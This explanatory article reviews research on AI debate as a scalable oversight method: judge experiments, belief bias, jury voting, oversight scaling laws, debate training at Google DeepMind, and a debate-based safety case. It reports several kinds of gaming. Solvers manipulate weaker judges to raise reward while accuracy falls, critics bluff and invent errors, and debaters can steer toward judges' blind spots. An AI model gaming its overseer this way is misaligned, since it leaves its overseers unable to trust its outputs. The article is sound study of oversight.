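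The judge labels each solution correct or incorrect. Elasky and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge who always says "correct" would be 75% accurate if 75% of solutions were right. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of solutions deserving the label that are given it). In this example, the judge who always says "correct" gets an F1 score of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.43.

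| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
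| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, accepting a wrong solution would reward the model for it.

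In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's remarks instead of testing them. The debating model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough for debate to succeed.

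Where debate worked, the judges scored within three points of the critic, in effect by relying on the critic's ability. Nobody had trained these critics to win, so the results don't show how a judge would cope with a critic that had learned to mislead.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal for an online forum, describes the result differently, saying that debate helped once the judge was above a threshold of capability. The code results fit this, since only the best of the three judges benefited. But the puzzle judges also benefited, although they could solve few of the puzzles alone. We can't choose between the explanations from this evidence, because there were only five pairings and the puzzles and code differ too much in difficulty.

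Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. When Elasky and colleagues cut everything after the opening statements, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. In the 2018 theory, extra turns let debate settle harder problems. These experiments provide hardly any evidence for that part of the theory, though they are good evidence that showing a judge an independent criticism helps.

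### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might "believe whatever they want to hear". Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, her opponent, Bob, may be unable to change the judge's mind, and his case may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

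Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, and found that it did better than consultancy. People whose general view is correct may still get the details wrong. For example, Rahman and colleagues point out that someone who correctly believes that masks work may misjudge whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

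Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Participants first said whether they thought the development existed, then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three short rounds, and the participant chose again.

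The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) after it, as 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

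The starting figure of 41.3% doesn't measure what the public knows. It partly reflects the design, because Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about equal, dropping some at random where one group was too large. The final figure of 57.6% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, and with 92 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The improvement is statistically significant, but judges started below chance and the data don't show that they ended above it. The comparison with consultancy isn't decisive either. The group that started ten points behind finished nine points ahead, but that final difference could easily be luck in samples this small.

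People who started with a false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more often than right. One reason may be that the judges had no verified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up. In the supersonic debate, one side said that Concorde entered service in 1976 and the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and the judges had to decide which model to believe without checking either claim.

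Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests).

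Model judges weaker than the debaters mostly gained little or got worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse after debate, falling from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if given good enough reasons, so it is hard to say whether a model that kept its answer was resisting good arguments or following instructions.

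*Confirmation bias* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier work on simple oversight methods, attributes part of their success to things the human evaluators knew and the models did not. People may do better than models because of this knowledge, but that advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias. Voting helps if each judge is right more often than wrong. If each is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 71% of the time. But if a misconception makes each judge right only 40% of the time, adding judges lowers accuracy to 35% with three and 29% with seven.

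Debaters can make this problem worse by choosing what to argue about. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots when the judge's errors are systematic. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that the jurors share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the institute had already identified such errors as a weak point for debate.

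Carro and colleagues tested human voting by forming 72 groups of three people who had separately read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Most of that gain came from the debate. About 59% of individuals in the experiments that supplied the votes were right afterwards, so unweighted voting added roughly four points. In one of those experiments, people then discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

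Results from panels of models fitted Voudouris's warning better. Expanding a panel from three to seven judges did not reliably help, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges also had different invented personas, so either the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the gain.

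Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined panels of models grading answers without a debate. In panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

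The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments did not know what the judges believed, and they defended statements they had been given. They therefore could not look for a judge's blind spot and build a case around it, which is the danger Voudouris described. Training debaters to win gives them an incentive to exploit blind spots in this way, a problem known as judge hacking.

### As the gap grows

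A method that works for today's judges and debaters may fail once the debaters are much stronger. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in strength between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four games: a debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a wargame. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, and calculated how well a weak model could oversee a strong one through a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next.

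At a gap of about 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. In chess, a gap of that size means the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. The games involve different tasks, so these results do not show that debate would beat another method on the same task. In all four games, the success rate fell further as the supervised system became stronger.

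## Experiments that train models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so the most direct test is to train models by debate and see whether they become more accurate and honest. Most of the experiments on judges could not test this, because their debaters were people or language models that had not been trained to win.

The 2018 paper warned that training might be unstable. Once both debaters are honest, neither practices exposing lies, and they may forget how. A debater that occasionally lies would then win and be rewarded, so lying would become more common until the debaters relearned how to catch it. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, where self-play had produced very strong players. But fixed rules decide who wins those games, so a Go program can't win by misleading the scorer.

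Another worry is that rewarding a model for persuading a judge resembles training it to deceive. The 2018 proposal's answer depends on its central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training will make lying rarer, but if the judge falls for lies, the same training will teach the model to tell them.

Arnesen and colleagues reported an early encouraging result in 2024. They trained language models by self-play to debate the QuALITY reading questions, and judges became more accurate when the debaters had learned to win. However, each debater defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment tested whether training debaters improves a judge's verdicts, not whether a model trained on those verdicts gives better answers of its own.

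### Learning mathematics from a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran that test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts instead of human ratings as the reward.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, after which a weaker model was supervising a stronger one, as might happen if a developer used last year's model to train this year's.

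In the single-player version, Alice writes a solution and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether her final answer is correct. Her reward, r, is the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, the judge also reads a critique by Bob, who receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same network plays Alice and Bob under different prompts and learns from both roles.

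Kenton and colleagues also trained a model on the true answers, to see how much it could learn from perfect feedback. In the other versions they used the true answers only to measure the results.

Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's feedback and perfect feedback, though the whole gap was only 4.7 percentage points.

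Kenton and colleagues think what happened after the peak matters more. Without debate, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, whereas with debate her accuracy stayed close to its peak. In mathematics, a developer could check the answers and keep the best version of the model, but debate is meant for tasks without an answer key. A developer who could see only the reward would have kept training the single-player model while it got worse.

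To find out why, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it doesn't overrate a judge that accepts every solution. The coefficient fell steadily without debate but stayed stable for much longer with it.

In the single-player version, Alice had learned to influence the verdict in ways other than solving the problem. One kind of manipulation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

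On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving compared this kind of failure to training a Go program against one weak opponent that never improves. The program learns moves that work only against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. With enough training, he said, "you'll get good at the proxy and bad at the real thing".

Slower learning may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch of training examples went towards improving Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly will take longer to discover how to exploit its judge. But in preliminary trials, debate against a critic that did not learn was no better than training without a critic, which suggests that the critic has to improve along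 with the solver.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether debaters cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues played versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved steadily against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved steadily against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

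### Keeping the critic in check

These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In early trials without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward carries no information about whether her mathematics is correct.

Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. They think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless something restrains the players. However, a word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

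Bob's behaviour also gives some support to the worry about deception. Under one version of the prompt, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved just as he did under the prompt to attack. Some of his criticisms identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

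The scoring explains this. In the 2018 game, Bob can give the same answer as Alice and compete to defend it better. In this experiment, he earns more only when the judge rejects Alice's answer, so he has an incentive to mislead the judge whenever she is right. One network plays both parts, so the same model learned both to solve problems more accurately and to argue against correct solutions.

The researchers instead tried rewarding Bob for the truth, using the answer key and a fixed set of Alice's solutions. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was his only task, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The experiments with untrained debaters had suggested that a critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, and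 this result shows that such an advantage may not be enough.

Two simpler ways of helping the judge did worse than ordinary single-player training. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking, and requiring Alice to write her work in numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster. A critique from Bob made the verdicts more reliable, and letting Alice reply to it helped further. With both, Alice was almost as accurate as she was in debates with the normal judge.

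In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply from Alice had made no difference. The experiments with untrained models had also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. Extra rounds may help only when the judge can't work out the answer itself, which is the situation debate is meant for.

The arguments themselves were less encouraging. With the weaker judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffing and often invented errors, and Alice's replies became more forceful and accusatory. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw Alice's reply, and her original solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative positive sign, though they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

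### When the critic learns to fool the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and MATH, a set of competition problems. The model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave room for improvement.

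This explanation is plausible. A critic that is already good at finding errors has little left to learn except persuasion, and a solver with shortened reasoning may improve just by using its few tokens better. But Kenton and colleagues' own critics worked on harder problems without shortened reasoning, and they still won by writing at length until the word limit prevented it. With the weaker judge, they invented errors despite the limit. Harder problems and longer reasoning therefore don't prevent judge hacking by themselves.

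The two experiments also used different models. Kenton and colleagues list another difference, which is that they trained all of their model's parameters. Comparing the results can't show which difference mattered. A better test would repeat one experiment with easier and harder problems while keeping everything else the same.

Gould and colleagues (2026) replaced training with a method that takes less compute, in which a model writes several outputs and a selection step keeps the best one. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy in this setup, but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. This seems to conflict with the results from Google DeepMind, where critics that did not learn failed. An ordinary critic may be enough here because choosing among several outputs gives a solver much less opportunity to discover a judge's weaknesses than a long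 training run does.

### What a safety case would need

More accurate answers in training don't establish that a model is safe to use. Developers would need to connect the training results to a safety case, a broader argument that the system won't cause serious harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) outline one from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that debate would solve outer alignment (ensuring that training rewards the behaviour its designers want) if it came with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

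Kenton and colleagues' experiment provides direct but limited evidence for the first premise, that winning debates requires honesty. Alice learned to give more correct answers, but the judge assessed only the final answer, so she could succeed with faulty reasoning. Bob's bluffing is evidence against the premise, at least when the judge is weak and the scoring rewards him only for attacking.

Exploration guarantees are assurances that training will lead the model to try the behaviour that earns the most reward, even if it would otherwise avoid it. Kenton and colleagues also have some evidence on this. They told Alice to give wrong answers, but with or without a critic, Alice learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test because they did not try it on a model that had learned to misbehave in earlier training.

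Neither experiment tested a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. In June 2026, Irving told the podcast's host, Tom Reed, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that current models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with these models therefore provide little evidence about long arguments between much stronger ones.

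This work also doesn't test the premise about human input, because the judge was a model and the researchers had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

Even if all four premises held, outer alignment would be only part of the problem. A model can earn a high reward for good behaviour without having the goals its designers intended, and then behave differently in new situations.

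### Disagreement about more capable systems

Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this last danger since they worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expects an abrupt change once models pass human ability, because all the evidence about their behaviour comes from below that point.

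Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Its developers trained it fairly successfully not to make racist statements when answering factual questions. After they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models might generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but thought it unwise to rely on this as much as AI companies do.

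In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, at the ILIAD III conference. The forum user gustaf published a written record, *Transcript* (2026). Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, could not align superintelligent systems. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

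Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute with a training result, because it concerns institutions as well as techniques. Even if debate worked, companies would still have to recognise this and choose it over cheaper methods. Irving had acknowledged a similar difficulty in June, when he said that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and that companies racing each other would struggle to adopt them. Debate training already takes more steps than single-player training to reach its peak. Irving thought a temporary pause might allow developers to use methods two to ten times slower, and that even modest government pressure could be enough to achieve this.

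Irving supports continuing the research even though, as he told Reed, no current method definitely works at scale. His new organisation, Resolution, aims to use mathematical models and small experiments to find out which methods would fail with superintelligent systems before anyone builds such systems. He hopes that a model whose behaviour is close enough to good when it surpasses human ability will help supervise its own further training and improve further. He considers it equally possible that a model will exploit its rewards more and more, or that some training methods lead to bad behaviour however well the model starts out.

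Christiano, another co-author of the 2018 proposal, also expects better training signals to help only for a while. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. Superintelligence that soon would leave little time for better graders to help.
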